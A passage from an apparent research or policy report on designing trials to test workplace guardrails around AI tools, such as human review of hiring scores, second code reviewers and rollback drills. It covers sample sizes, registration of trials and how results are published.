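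Registration also shows when trial results go unpublished. If the 20 companies in the earlier example had registered their trials, readers would know that ten results were missing. A company worried about its reputation can register under a description that doesn't identify it.

For each output, the records should include the model and version, the instructions it received, the cut-off score and the date. In a study by He and colleagues, their company's logs did not record which model a developer used, so they tried to detect the effect of three major releases from the dates alone. As a check, they invented a fourth release in August 2025, when no new model had come out. The fake release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, and they concluded that they could not separate the effect of better models from that of everything else that was changing.

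A null result from a small trial can't rule out a large benefit. Suppose two trials of a second reviewer both find escaped defects in 5 percent of pull requests, whether or not there was a second reviewer. In a trial with 1,000 pull requests per group, the margin of error for the difference is about 1.9 percentage points, so the second reviewer could still be preventing more than a third of the defects. With 6,735 per group, the margin is 0.7 points, and a company can reasonably conclude that the benefit is small. The published result should therefore include the confidence interval, not just a statement that the difference wasn't significant.

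The report should also describe how the guardrail worked in practice. Wang and Baiocchi note that a null result sometimes means that useful help came in an unhelpful form. For example, if a second reviewer gets the request at five on a Friday, a null result may reflect bad scheduling rather than the value of a second review.

### Which studies to run first

These five studies are ranked by how much a clear answer would change what employers do, relative to the cost of getting it. The sample sizes are illustrative and assume 80 percent power and a 5 percent significance level.

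| Rank | Study | What it would settle | Approximate size and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Review in hiring: half the recruiters judge each applicant before seeing the AI's score | Whether the order of work raises the catch rate from 50 to 70 percent | 36 recruiters with ten seeds each. Low cost |
| 2 | Fallback in software: half the teams practise rollback, then all repair a planted fault in a test copy | Whether practice shortens recovery by 20 minutes | 72 teams for half a day each, plus the practice. Moderate cost |
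| 3 | Review of code: a random half of pull requests get a second reviewer | Whether escaped defects fall from 5 to 4 percent | 13,470 pull requests and over 2,000 hours of review. High cost |
| 4 | Monitoring in hiring: half the employers get monthly reports on missed errors at once, the rest six months later | Whether feedback raises the catch rate from 20 to 30 percent | 58 employers with 20 seeds each. High cost |
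| 5 | Fallback in hiring: recruiters start and stop using the AI at random times | Whether they can still do the work without it | A year or more and many recruiters. Very high cost |

The first study ranks first because an employer could adopt the new order of work immediately, and because it addresses the guardrail that employers rely on most. If each recruiter's decisions were uncorrelated, the study would need 91 seeds per group. With the correlation of 0.1 used earlier, it would need 173, or 18 recruiters per group. At a seeding rate of 1 percent, the 36 recruiters would process 36,000 applications in total, but they would be doing that work anyway. The extra work is mainly preparing the seeds, and all the recruiters can receive the same ones.

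The rollback study needs few teams because it measures time, and every team provides a result. If recovery times have a standard deviation of 30 minutes, detecting a difference of 20 minutes takes

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 20² ≈ 36 teams per group.

The company in the code example has enough. Running the drill on a test copy keeps customers safe, but teams that know a drill is coming will respond faster than they would to a real incident at three in the morning. A surprise drill during working hours would be more realistic.

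The second-reviewer trial ranks third because it takes many hours. A company that already requires two reviewers could run it in fewer hours by removing one reviewer from a random selection of low-risk changes, as long as it stops the trial if serious defects increase.

With 58 employers, the monitoring study will work only if the correlation within employers is about 0.05 or less. Its staggered start eventually gives every employer the reports, which should make recruitment easier. The last study ranks last because of its cost and because it varies the AI itself rather than a guardrail, but it would show whether manual screening is a workable fallback in practice.

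A head of recruitment can approve the first study, together with the company's lawyers and data protection officer, and a single staffing agency may have enough recruiters for it. A chief technology officer can approve the two software studies. Vendors of hiring software are the best partners for the fourth study, because one vendor may serve hundreds of employers and already stores the scores. Each employer would still have to agree. The fifth study needs an employer large enough to run two ways of working side by side for a year.

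The agreement behind the study by He and colleagues is a useful model. The company supplied anonymised records and took no part in the analysis or writing, no employee was an author, and the researchers published their statistical code, though the data stayed private. An agreement for a guardrail trial should add a clause that lets the researchers publish whatever they find. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing results that are too sensitive to publish in full with outside auditors or selected officials. An auditor who holds the registered plan could at least confirm that the company ran the trial it promised and reported the main outcome.
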